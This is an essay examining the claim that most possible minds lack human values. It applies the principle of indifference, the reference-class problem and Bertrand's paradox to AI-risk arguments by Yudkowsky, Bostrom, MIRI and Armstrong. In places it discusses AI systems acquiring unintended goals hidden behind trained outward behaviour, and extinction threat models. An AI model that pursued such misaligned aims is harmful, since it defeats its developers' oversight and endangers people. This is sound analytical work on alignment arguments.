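# Do most possible minds lack human values? The principle of indifference and the measurement of mind space

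## What the claim says and what is needed to check it

Mind space is the set of all possible minds, under some stated definition of "mind". Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that human minds take up a tiny part of this set, so a mind not made with great care will probably not share human values. In short, they claim that most possible minds lack human values, meaning final aims (things a mind pursues for their own sake) whose pursuit would be good by roughly human standards.

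The claim that most possible minds lack human values is about a proportion. Anyone can check the proportion of red marbles in a jar by counting, but possible minds are harder to count. Mind space is infinite unless someone sets a limit, it has no agreed coordinates, and different ways of counting its members can give different proportions. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers and mathematicians have argued over how to assign probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours one over another. The oldest answer, usually called the principle of indifference, gives every possibility the same probability. Much of the dispute about possible minds is about whether applying this principle to them is justified.

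### The claim in its sources

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the picture its best-known form in 2008, in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. He describes a map on which all humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much from one another. An ellipse of transhuman minds surrounds the dot. These minds are perhaps far smarter than any human but still people in some sense. A region of posthuman minds, which transhumans might grow into, surrounds the ellipse. The rest of the map holds minds in general, including AIs too strange to count even as posthuman. He writes that two AI designs might have less in common than a human has with a petunia.

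Nick Bostrom made the same point in an academic paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He writes that human minds form "a small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, he argues, because we judge difference by the range of existing humans. In the wider space they are close neighbours, and a microscope would show the same layered cortex and types of neuron in both. Bostrom adds that an evolved alien might well care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

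Both descriptions are of human minds, but the claim is about human values, and the region of human minds need not match the region of minds with human values. On Yudkowsky's map, the transhuman ellipse extends well beyond the dot and still contains people. A machine with no cortex might pursue aims that humans would applaud. Bostrom compares the architecture of brains, and he adds in a note that differences that look small can have profound effects on function. So the tight clustering of human minds does not show how much of mind space has good final aims.

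Later statements deal with goals directly. In *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, MIRI says that "most possible goals an ASI could exhibit would be very bad for us", where ASI (artificial superintelligence) means AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published the same year, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares write that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". In an online supplement to the book, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they call caring about humans in the right way "a small, narrow target".

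The size of the target depends on how closely a mind must match human values to count as having them. Yudkowsky and Soares require a close match. They imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a preference for novelty, and they expect it to repeat the same best day forever, which they count as a catastrophe. They also list ways an AI could want free people to get what they want and still ruin things. It might grant every request, including one to destroy humanity, or govern for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s. They allow that an AI aiming at whatever humans are trying to do would not need a complete list of human desires, but they doubt that present methods could produce such an AI.

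Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, disputes the book on this point. He argues that an AI can follow instructions safely without human-like motives, and that this leaves a larger margin for error. Whether such an AI counts as having human values depends on the definition, so anyone counting minds with human values needs to state a threshold first.

### Three readings

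The sentence "possible minds mostly lack human values" does duty for three different statements:

- the existence reading: some possible minds lack human values;
- the majority reading: most possible minds lack human values;
- the forecast reading: a future AI will probably lack human values.

In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argues for the existence reading. He considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim that every mind does X then has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, since one counterexample refutes it, and a claim that at least one mind does X has as many chances to be true. He concludes that we should resist saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do.

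For any property that a mind could consistently have or lack, the trillion-bit argument makes it equally plausible that some mind has the property and that some other mind lacks it. Minds with the property and minds without it cannot both be a majority of the same space, so the argument cannot show which are more common. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, written for the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky restates his argument with a space a million bits wide and describes it as generic enough to apply to any property of a mind. He values it mainly as a way to correct the habit of thinking of an AI as a strange new kind of person.

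The orthogonality thesis is also an existence claim. Bostrom says that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He notes that this concerns logical possibility and leaves open how easy it would be in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction in *Orthogonality*, another supplement to their book. They say that the thesis has no bearing on how hard it is to create an AI with a particular objective, and that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

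That last remark also separates the majority reading from the forecast, which needs some account of how the builders arrive at a particular design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 990 of 1,000 possible designs lack human values. If the builders are equally likely to end up with any design, the chance of a good one is 1 percent. If their methods instead make each of the ten good designs a thousand times as likely as each of the others, the chance rises to 10,000 divided by 10,990, or about 91 percent. Most designs lack human values in both cases, but the forecast is true only in the first. Conversely, if 900 of the designs have human values but the builders' methods make each of the other hundred 100 times as likely as each good one, the outcome is probably bad even though most designs are good.

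People easily confuse the readings. In its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, MIRI asks what motives to expect from a superintelligent machine, and answers that there is no reason to expect human-like ones, because human minds are a tiny dot in the space of possible designs. This answers a request for a forecast with a claim about the size of a region. The FAQ makes one exception, for whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular human brain. The exception is sensible, but it depends entirely on how an emulation would be made, since emulations lie in the same vast space as all other possible minds.

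In a 2016 comment on Arbital, Anton Geraschenko made a related complaint about the orthogonality thesis. He argued that people can read it as "true-but-useless" when they defend it and as "useful-but-implausible" when they draw conclusions from it, and that they may not notice the switch. This criticism applies to someone who proves the existence reading and then relies on the forecast, but not to someone who defends the forecast on separate grounds, as Yudkowsky and Soares also try to do.

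### Measure, probability and a die

A claim about "most" possible minds, unlike a claim about "some", requires a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to subsets of a space so that the sizes of disjoint parts add up. Length is a measure on a line, area is a measure on a map, and counting is a measure on a finite list. A measure is normalizable if the whole space has a finite, non-zero size, because dividing the size of each part by the size of the whole then gives probabilities that sum to one.

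The measure gives only shares. Turning a share into a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, requires a further rule, and Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied the classic one. He sorted the possible outcomes into equally possible cases, meaning those about whose existence we are equally undecided. The probability of an event is then the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number of all cases. Johannes von Kries later called the assumption behind this rule the principle of insufficient reason. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name, the principle of indifference, and limited it to situations in which we know nothing that points to unequal probabilities.

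If each face of an ordinary die, labelled 1 to 6, has size one, the whole has size six, and indifference between the faces gives each a credence of 1/6. But someone could also list the outcomes as "6" and "not 6". These are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so a careless use of the principle gives each a credence of 1/2. The answers differ because they rely on different descriptions of the same throw. A parametrization is a way of labelling the members of a space with numbers or strings. For a die, it is clear which one to use, because turning the cube can move any face to the place of any other, but no turn moves "6" to the place of "not 6".

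The die is an easy case partly because it has finitely many faces, so equal shares exist and add up to one. The cube's physical symmetry also gives a reason to assign equal probabilities to the faces rather than to some other list of outcomes. If we replace the numbers 1 to 6 with their squares, each face still gets 1/6. In a continuous space, relabelling can change the answer, as Bertrand's paradox about random chords of a circle shows. Anyone can also test the result for the die by throwing it a few thousand times. Nobody has a comparable record of draws from mind space, or knows of a symmetry that maps one goal onto another.

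MIRI's *The Problem* warns that it would be a fallacy to conclude that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones because we don't know the specifics of what a superintelligence would do. The warning is correct. "Good" and "bad" are a two-item list like "6" and "not 6", and ignorance does not justify splitting the probability evenly between them. With the die, however, we could replace 1/2 with 1/6 because we knew about its faces. To replace 1/2 with some tiny number for goals, we would need a finer list of goals and a reason to treat its entries as equally likely, and ignorance of the specifics provides neither.

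The same goes for a comparison in *IABIED Book Review*, which summarizes the book's case and the replies to it. To explain how Yudkowsky and Soares can be so confident about an outcome they call unpredictable, the reviewer notes that a lottery ticket holder who has no idea which number will come up can still be nearly certain of losing. This answers the objection that confidence and ignorance can never go together, but the ticket holder's confidence depends on knowing roughly how many tickets there are and that each is equally likely to be drawn.

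### The argument in numbered steps

The argument from mind space to a forecast is a counting argument, in which one infers that an X is more likely than a Y because there are more Xs than Ys. To state it explicitly, let M be the set of possible minds, H the subset with human values, and μ a measure on M.

1. The mind that someone will build belongs to M.
2. H has a tiny share of M: μ(H)/μ(M) is close to zero.
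3. We have no evidence that favours H over other parts of M of the same size.
4. Where we have no evidence that favours one possibility over another, we should give them equal credence. (This is the principle of indifference, which the argument applies to parts of M that have equal size under μ.)
5. So our credence that the mind will have human values should be μ(H)/μ(M), which is close to zero.

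If M is divided into N parts of equal size and H fills k of them, the principle of indifference gives each part a credence of 1/N. These credences add up to k/N for H, which is the share of M that H takes up. For example, if H fills three of a million equal parts, its credence is three in a million.

Step 2 is the majority reading and step 5 is the forecast. Step 4 uses the principle of indifference explicitly. Step 2 usually relies on it too, though less visibly, in the choice of μ. The usual choice is a uniform measure, which gives equal weight to every member of the space or to equal stretches of a chosen parametrization. Both steps must use the same measure. The conclusion does not follow if a writer finds H tiny by counting program texts but then spreads credence evenly over the weights that a mind might put on various goals.

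Step 3 is a stronger assumption than its wording suggests, since AI developers try to produce systems that people approve of and train them on human data. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases their reason for believing something like step 3, which is that knowing natural selection or training on data shaped a mind is little help in predicting what it will want outside the setting that shaped it. Nobody could easily have predicted from the logic of selection that humans would like sucralose, or sex with contraception. Step 3 looks reasonable if training is equally little help in predicting what an AI will later want, because the builders' intentions then make no difference to the forecast. But if training is even moderately informative, step 3 fails, and the size of H no longer determines the forecast.

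A defender can also leave out steps 3 and 4 and argue from the training process itself, as MIRI does later in *The Problem*. MIRI argues that developers grow modern AIs rather than design them piece by piece, and that training rewards outward behaviour but cannot check for inner aims, so the resulting aims will tend to be unpredictable stand-ins for the ones the developers wanted. This is a causal argument, and it could succeed even if most possible minds were benevolent. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, which attacks the book, reads the phrase "no matter how it was trained" as part of such an argument and asks for evidence about existing training methods to support it, which seems the right demand. The two lines of argument often appear together, as when the reviewer in *IABIED Book Review* sums up the book's case as a narrow target plus a poor aim. But an archer who rarely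 hits the bullseye may still put most arrows near it. The chance of a hit equals the target's share of the field only if the arrows land without regard to the target.

Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want, none of which uses a random draw. One can reason from what competent designers intend, from the original human if the mind is a copy of a brain, or from the intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, that would serve almost any final goal. The first two rely on the kind of evidence that, according to step 3, we lack.

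### The order of the check

Checking the claim requires several choices that the numbered argument leaves open, and they have to be made in order because each depends on the ones before it. The first step is to define the population, which means deciding whether M includes every program that could run or only the minds that people might plausibly build, and where the threshold for human values lies. With a die, this step takes no thought because everyone can see the six faces.

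The next step is description, which means choosing a parametrization. One can list the same minds by program text, by the weights they put on different goals, or by how they behave, and mind space has no symmetry like a die's to pick out the right list. One can then choose a weighting, which is a measure over the minds as described. The measure must be normalizable to yield probabilities, and spreading it evenly over an infinite list raises difficulties that don't arise with the six faces of a die.

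Robustness is the question of whether "most" still holds under the weightings other reasonable people might choose. Those who think a rough count is good enough have their strongest argument here, since H might be small under every weighting that anybody has reason to take seriously, and then nobody would need to find the single correct one. Belief comes last, because even a robust share is a fact about a space of possibilities. Turning that share into a credence about a particular machine requires either step 3 or direct evidence about how the people who build that machine choose and train it.

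## Choosing which minds to count

In 1876 the logician John Venn imagined John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, and asked how likely Smith was to live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to several groups, including Englishmen, fifty-year-olds and tuberculosis patients, whose members reach sixty-one at different rates. A reference class is the group to which someone assigns a case and in which they count the share with a given property. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the difficulty of choosing one the reference-class problem.

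The same difficulty arises for an AI. The first superintelligent machine, if anybody builds one, will belong to several classes, including computer programs, agents with goals, and products of a particular team using particular methods. The share of members with human values may differ between these classes. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argues that even "AI" is a poor choice of class, and compares having a word for AI to having a word for everything that isn't a duck.

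### Why every account of probability has the problem

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argues that the reference-class problem affects every account of probability that could guide anyone's decisions. Philosophers usually treat it as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability as the share of cases in which something happens. On Laplace's classical account, a probability depends on how we divide the possibilities into equally possible cases. On the logical account, probability is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, so it changes with the evidence. On the propensity account, probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and a single throw of a die is an instance of many set-ups, depending on how much detail we include about the height and spin.

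Subjectivists take probabilities to be degrees of belief, or credences. Some require only that a person's credences be consistent with one another, so Smith's doctor can have a credence about Smith without choosing a reference class. But Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they don't make clear why anyone should rely on the resulting numbers. If a subjectivist adds a rule that credences should match observed frequencies, the doctor again has to decide which frequencies to use.

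Hájek distinguishes a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is to say what the probability of Smith's survival really is. Hájek's answer is that probability always relates two things. There is a probability that Smith survives given that he is an Englishman, and another given that he has tuberculosis, and these do not conflict. Textbooks usually define such conditional probabilities by a ratio:

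P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek instead takes P(A | B) as basic. One reason to prefer this is that the ratio is undefined when P(B) is zero, even if the conditional probability is clear. This matters for minds because the ones people can build might have zero size in an infinite mind space, and we could still ask how many of them have human values.

Hájek concedes that his proposal does not solve the epistemological problem of deciding which conditional probability to act on. Applied to minds, his proposal means that nobody can assess "the probability that a mind has human values" until someone says which minds are in the population. Writers on AI have used at least five populations.

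### Programs and optimization processes

In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) starts from all programs. He reasons that if materialism is true, software could accurately simulate any human or animal mind, so he treats minds as the programs that would show intelligence if run in a suitable body, real or virtual. Every program is a string of binary digits, so each one corresponds to a whole number and they can all be listed in order. This population is attractive because it includes every mind a computer could run and doesn't require guessing what engineers will do.

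Most programs are not minds. A payroll program has no final aims, so it lacks human values only in the way that a rock does. If we count such programs, the claim that most of the population lacks human values is trivially true and gives no reason to worry about AI.

Removing the programs that are not minds is hard because, as Yampolskiy acknowledges, no universal definition of a mind exists. He cites Aaron Sloman, who wrote about the structure of the space of possible minds in 1984 and rejected a simple division between things with minds and things without. Yampolskiy also considers counting universal Turing machines as a type of mind. These are simple devices that can run any program, and one of them needs only 22 instructions.

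Even an agreed definition of a mind would not settle which programs to count. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Yampolskiy suggests putting an arbitrary time limit on the test, but this changes which minds are counted. To show that there are infinitely many minds, he imagines one that pauses for a nanosecond after every step, another that pauses for two, and so on without end. Any time limit would exclude all but finitely many of these.

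He also argues for this conclusion by imagining that we copy a mind whose favourite number is N, change the number to N+1, and repeat. If one new fact makes a new mind, any single design, whether benevolent or murderous, yields infinitely many minds of the same kind. Anyone who counts programs therefore has to decide whether to count designs or individual minds, since the benevolent share can differ between the two counts.

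Yampolskiy describes human minds, about 100 billion so far, as a small subset of constant size, and adds that the same is true of dog minds and bug minds. Any finite group is tiny compared with an infinite list, so this kind of smallness isn't specific to humans.

Yudkowsky places his map of mind space inside a larger space of optimization processes, which steer outcomes towards some narrow range. This population includes natural selection, which produces complex organs without thinking. It arguably also includes AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which according to Yudkowsky could not recognize itself in a mirror. A process can be dangerous without being a mind, which is a good reason to include such processes in a discussion of risk. But it is unclear what it would mean for natural selection to have human values, since it doesn't have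 final aims in the way a person does. Evolution on Earth could also count as one process or as a separate process for each species, and we can't calculate what share of the population has human values without knowing what counts as one member.

### Agents and goals

If we count only agents with goals, we exclude payroll programs, and every remaining agent has final aims that we can compare with human ones. Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis for a population of this kind, which he calls possible artificial intellects. Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. In a footnote, he calls deciding what counts as a goal-based agent "very tricky" and settles for an informal test, under which an agent has goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances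 has ice cream among its goals.

If that were the only test, a marble in a bowl would have the goal of reaching the bottom. The definition of an agent therefore needs a threshold of competence, and Armstrong gives several. An AI must be able to achieve goals in varied and general situations. A human-level AI must do any task at least as well as an average human, and a superhuman AI must do better than the best human at all or almost all tasks.

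The choice of competence threshold can affect the share of minds with human values even if intelligence and goals are orthogonal. On Arbital's account, the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which combinations are possible: some possible AIs make paperclips and others are nice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 highly competent agents have human values, compared with 10 of 900 less competent ones. Every combination exists, but the share with human values is 90 percent above the threshold and about 1 percent below it.

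*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the name "orthogonality" because people tend to read it as "not correlated", which the essay argues would imply that AI alignment is extremely unlikely. People do tend to read it that way, but the implication doesn't follow. If goals were uncorrelated with intelligence, the share of minds with human values would be the same at every level of intelligence, and that share could still be large.

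Armstrong also leaves some agents out. He writes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. Few of these goals resemble human ones, so excluding them probably raises the share of agents with human values, though nobody knows by how much.

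Other writers count goals instead of agents. MIRI does this in *The Problem* when it claims that most possible goals would be very bad for us. This approach has the advantage of focusing on final aims and ignoring differences between minds that may not matter, such as whether they have a cortex. However, the share of goals that are good can differ from the share of agents that have good goals. Suppose that only one of 100 possible goals is good, but that 9,900 possible agents pursue it while each of the other goals has a single agent. Then about 99 percent of the agents have a good goal.

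It is also unclear what belongs on a list of goals. Armstrong points out that an agent can have a logically impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic. He also describes "anti-agents", whose only goal is to frustrate some other agent that need not exist, and merged agents, which pursue a negotiated mixture of the original agents' goals. Counting every anti-agent's goal and every mixture separately makes the list much longer and may change the share of good goals on it.

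### Systems that people could build

A forecast concerns what people will build, so the most relevant population seems to be the systems that people could build. Armstrong begins with theoretical agents such as AIXI, which would pursue any goal that we can express as a reward signal. No real computer could run AIXI, so he next asks which agents could physically exist. He imagines a super-agent with unlimited resources that designs a practical machine to pursue its own goal. The super-agent would find the best feasible design, but for some strange goals even that design might be poor. Armstrong replies that anyone who denies that a capable machine could have a certain goal must also hold that a highly motivated human society would fail to design one, even with a million years to try, and he argues that this is hard to believe.

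He then argues that if we can build human-level AIs at all, we can probably build ones with the goals of any actual human, from saints to serial killers. We could make these goals more extreme by rewarding a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour. We could also add a subroutine that threatens to erase the rest of the AI unless it pursues some assigned goal.

Armstrong considers superhuman AIs the most vulnerable part of his case, because humans would build them indirectly, through a process such as repeated self-improvement. He finds it plausible that such a process could not produce some types of goal. But he thinks it very unlikely that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals, since designers who suspected this would try to prevent it. He also argues that if we could build an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions,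 we could attach it to a human-level AI with any goal. The human-level AI would ask the oracle what each action would lead to, then choose the action that best served its goal.

Armstrong's thesis becomes weaker when he applies it to agents we could build. He first argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He says his results cannot prove this for agents we could build, although they make it more likely. For those agents he defends only the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. He makes a good case that the range of buildable goals is wide, but he never counts anything, and a wide range is compatible with any share of good goals.

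*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* also accuses Armstrong of being unclear about whether he is claiming theoretical possibility or something stronger. His remarks about practice make the stronger interpretation hard to defend. He expects a specific team to build the first AIs using specific methods, which will "likely focus on a narrow target in the space of goals". For AI designers, he sees the thesis mainly as a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they have to carefully instil the ones they want.

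Which minds count as "buildable" also depends on who builds them, when and by what method. One company using next year's methods could build far fewer kinds of mind than humanity could in a thousand years. Armstrong includes systems that we could build indirectly, which expands the population. If AIs can design their successors, and those successors can design others, the population may grow back towards including every physically possible mind.

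Which minds count as buildable depends just as much on the method of building. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, remarks that humans easily make more human intelligences and often start the process by accident. If having children counts as a way of building minds, the buildable population includes billions of ordinary people. People who worry about AI don't mean to include them, but they need to specify a method that leaves them out.

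### Three shares from one list

The share of minds with human values depends heavily on which population is counted. Suppose there are 1,000,000 programs, of which 1,000 are agents, and 10 of the agents have human values. The programs that are not agents have no final aims. One method can build 50 of the agents, including 8 of the 10 with human values.

| Population | Members | Members with human values | Share |
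|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% |
| Agents | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Agents that the method can build | 50 | 8 | 16% |

A machine built by this method belongs to all three populations. The shares are all correct, and in Hájek's terms they are conditional probabilities with different conditions. The last share is higher because the method can build 80 percent of the agents with human values but only about 4 percent of the others (42 of 990).

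Most members lack human values in every row, so the majority reading is true of all three populations. But the last share is 16,000 times the first, and someone deciding whether to switch the machine on would care about the difference. The builders could also reverse the majority by adding a test that rejects 38 of the 42 bad agents and none of the good ones, since 8 of the remaining 12, or about 67 percent, would have human values. Narrowing the class does not always raise the share, though. A different method that builds 50 of the other 950 agents could include at most two with human values, or 4 percent.

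### The narrowest class with good data

Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. If a doctor has good records for fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, they are a better guide to John Smith's future than records for Englishmen in general. In the example above, anyone who knows how the machine was made should prefer 16 percent to 1 percent. This advice is sensible, and people regularly follow it with success.

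Choosing the narrowest class has limits. The narrowest class of all contains only the machine itself, so the share with human values is either 0 or 100 percent, and we don't know which. Two classes can also overlap without one falling inside the other. Suppose that 80 percent of AIs trained on human text have human values, compared with 5 percent of AIs trained by trial and error to make money, and that a new AI has had both kinds of training. If few earlier AIs have had both, the two percentages are compatible with almost any share among those few. Reichenbach thought that in such cases we should draw no conclusion until we have data on the overlap.

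*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that making predictions about many individuals at once lessens the reference class problem, and that purely statistical tools can efficiently minimize it, but concludes that these tools cannot solve it for a single individual. A bank predicting whether thousands of borrowers will repay their loans is therefore in a better position than someone making a forecast about the first superintelligence, which is a single case.

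Reichenbach's rule leaves little role for a claim about all possible minds. If we know anything relevant about how a machine was built and have data on similar machines, the rule favours that narrower class. Without such data, we would normally use a wider class, as a doctor without records on a rare disease might use records for all patients of the same age. The doctor has more records for the wider group, but nobody has records for all possible minds, and any share of them we assign to one kind of mind comes from a measure that someone has chosen.

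A defender of the claim could reply that the wide share is a starting credence, which we should adjust for what we know about the builders. This is legitimate, but it makes the choice of population matter less than it seems. In the invented example, the odds that an agent has human values are 10 to 990. The method can build 80 percent of the agents with human values and about 4 percent of those without them, a ratio of about 19 to 1. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 8 to 42, or a probability of 16 percent.

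If we start from all programs, the odds are much worse, at 10 to 999,990. But the method can build only 42 of those 999,990, so the ratio rises to about 19,000 and the answer is again 16 percent. We get the wrong answer if we take the odds from one population and the ratio from another. For example, combining the odds for all programs with the ratio of 19 for agents gives about 0.02 percent.

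## How the description of a mind changes the answer

Two people can agree on which minds to count and still disagree about what share of them have human values, because weight spread evenly over one set of parameters for describing minds can be very uneven over another. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand demonstrated this effect of parameter choice in the late 1880s with a problem about circles.

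### A random chord

A chord is a straight line that joins two points on a circle. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then draw a chord of that circle at random. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

Let the circle have radius 1. Each side of the triangle is then √3 long and lies at a distance of 1/2 from the centre. By Pythagoras's theorem, a chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(1 − d²), which is greater than √3 exactly when d is less than 1/2. So the longer chords are the ones that pass within 1/2 of the centre. The principle of indifference gives three different probabilities for this, depending on how we describe a chord:

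- By its endpoints: fix one end and turn the triangle so that a corner sits there. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer only if its other end falls on the arc opposite the fixed end. If every position of the other end is equally likely, the probability is 1/3.
- By its distance from the centre: fix the chord's direction, which makes no difference to its length. The distance can be anything from 0 to 1, and the chord is longer if the distance is below 1/2. If equal stretches of distance are equally likely, the probability is 1/2.
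- By its midpoint: the chord is longer if its midpoint falls inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2 with the same centre. The small circle has area π/4 and the large one has area π. If equal areas are equally likely to contain the midpoint, the probability is 1/4.

Bertrand wrote of these answers, "None of the three is wrong, none is correct, the question is badly posed" (translated by the philosopher of science John Norton in *Problems for Probability*).

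### Why an even spread becomes uneven

Bas van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, gives a simpler example with the same structure. A factory makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long, and we want the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm. If we spread probability evenly over edge lengths, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with an edge of at most 1 cm also has a face area of at most 1 cm² and a volume of at most 1 cm³, and vice versa. Face areas range from 0 to 4 cm², so an even spread over area gives 1/4. Volumes range from 0 to 8 cm³, so an even spread over volume gives 1/8.

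The cause is a standard fact about changing variables. Suppose a quantity X has probability density f(x), which means that the area under f between two values is the probability that X lies between them. Let Y be another description of the same thing, so that each value y corresponds to exactly one value x = h(y). The density of Y is then

f(h(y)) × |h′(y)|

where h′(y) is the rate at which x changes as y changes. If f is constant, the density of Y is constant only if h′ is constant too, which happens when the two descriptions are related by a straight line. Switching from centimetres to inches is therefore harmless. Cubing is not.

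For the cubes, let X be the edge length, with a constant density of 1/2 between 0 and 2, and let Y be the volume. Then h(y) is the cube root of y, and the density of the volume is 1/(6y^(2/3)), which is higher for smaller cubes. The area under it from 0 to 1 is 1/2, which matches the answer by length. A factory with evenly spread edge lengths therefore makes half its cubes in the lowest eighth of the volume range and only about 4 percent in the highest eighth.

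The same formula accounts for the chords. Nicola Cufaro Petroni (2018), in *Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain*, works through the change from midpoints to distances and shows that an even spread over one rules out an even spread over the other. We can compare all three of Bertrand's answers by converting each into a density for the distance d:

| Description with an even spread | Density of d | Probability that d is below 1/2 |
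|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | 2/(π√(1 − d²)) | 1/3 |
| Distance from the centre | 1 | 1/2 |
| Midpoint | 2d | 1/4 |

Cufaro Petroni concludes that probability theory contains no inconsistency here, because the three answers use three different distributions and "at random" could mean any of them. This is correct, but it doesn't defend the principle of indifference, which is supposed to tell us which distribution to use. In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) interpret the paradox as a proof that what they call labelling invariance fails, meaning that renaming the outcomes can change the probabilities that indifference gives.

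### A mind with two aims

Van Fraassen also discusses a puzzle by the mathematician Richard von Mises, which carries over directly to minds. A glass holds 10 cc of liquid, including at least 1 cc each of wine and water, and we want the probability that at least half of the liquid is water. Spreading probability evenly over the proportion of water gives 50 percent. Spreading it evenly over the ratio of wine to water gives 10 percent, and over the ratio of water to wine, 90 percent.

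Now suppose that a mind mixes two aims instead of two liquids. It gives weight t to human welfare and weight 1 − t to some other aim, such as making paperclips, and it prefers whichever outcome has the highest value of

t × (human welfare) + (1 − t) × (paperclips).

Let t lie between 0.1 and 0.99, and let a mind count as having human values when t is at least 0.9. The population, the threshold and the two aims are now fixed.

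One way to describe these minds is by t itself. The minds with human values fill the stretch from 0.9 to 0.99, so an even spread gives them a share of

(0.99 − 0.9) / (0.99 − 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.89 = 10.1 percent.

We could instead describe each mind by the ratio (1 − t)/t, which is the amount of welfare it would give up for one more paperclip. This ratio is 9 when t is 0.1, about 0.1111 when t is 0.9 and about 0.0101 when t is 0.99. The share is

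(0.1111 − 0.0101) / (9 − 0.0101) = 0.1010 / 8.9899 = 1.1 percent.

Or we could use the ratio t/(1 − t), the number of paperclips the mind would give up for one more unit of welfare. This is about 0.1111 when t is 0.1, 9 when t is 0.9 and 99 when t is 0.99. The share is

(99 − 9) / (99 − 0.1111) = 90 / 98.8889 = 91.0 percent.

So most of these minds lack human values under two of the descriptions and most have them under the third, although each mind is the same under all three.

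The figure of 91.0 percent depends heavily on the upper limit of t. As t approaches 1, t/(1 − t) grows without bound, so a small extension at the top of the range of t adds an enormous stretch to the range of ratios. Changing only the upper limit gives these shares:

| Upper limit of t | Even over t | Even over (1 − t)/t | Even over t/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.9% | 0.7% | 52.9% |
| 0.99 | 10.1% | 1.1% | 91.0% |
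| 0.999 | 11.0% | 1.2% | 99.1% |

With an even spread over t/(1 − t), minds with human values are a majority whenever the upper limit on t is above about 0.947. If t can reach 1, which describes a mind that cares only about human welfare, the ratio has no upper limit and can't be spread evenly. The other ratio, (1 − t)/t, has the same problem as t approaches 0. With an even spread over that ratio, lowering the lower limit on t from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the share of minds with human values from 1.1 percent to 0.1 percent.

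An even spread over one description of a mind looks lopsided under the others. Someone who believes that most minds lack human values could object that an even spread over t/(1 − t) puts half the weight on minds with t above 0.98, which few people would choose deliberately. But to someone who thinks in ratios, an even spread over t looks just as lopsided, because it puts half the weight on the lowest 1.1 percent of the range of t/(1 − t).

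Another defect of the weight t is that it depends on the units in which we measure welfare. Suppose one unit of welfare was a good day for one person, and we change it to a good week. Every mind keeps the same preferences, but the weights that express them change. Minds that had weights of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.99 now have weights of about 0.438, 0.984 and 0.999. An even spread over the new weights gives minds with human values a share of 2.5 percent, down from 10.1 percent, although we are counting the same minds above the same line. The ratio t/(1 − t) becomes seven times as large for every mind, so the share it gives stays at 91.0 percent. An even spread over "how much a mind cares" is therefore less neutral than it sounds, though this doesn't make the ratio the right description.

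### Finite lists

Cufaro Petroni claims that Bertrand's paradoxes arise only for uncountable sets, which are infinite sets too large to put in a numbered list, such as all the real numbers between 0 and 100. If he is right, a finite list of minds might avoid these results.

His main example is the probability that a random number between 0 and 100 is greater than 50. For real numbers, an even spread gives 1/2. The squares of these numbers run from 0 to 10,000, and an even spread over that range gives a probability of 3/4 that the square is greater than 2,500, which is the same event. The conflict doesn't arise for the whole numbers from 1 to 100, because each square has the same probability as its number, as it would if we squared the numbers on a die. In a continuous space, single points usually have zero probability, so their probabilities don't determine the probabilities of intervals.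 Squaring stretches some intervals more than others, so an even spread over the numbers is not an even spread over their squares.

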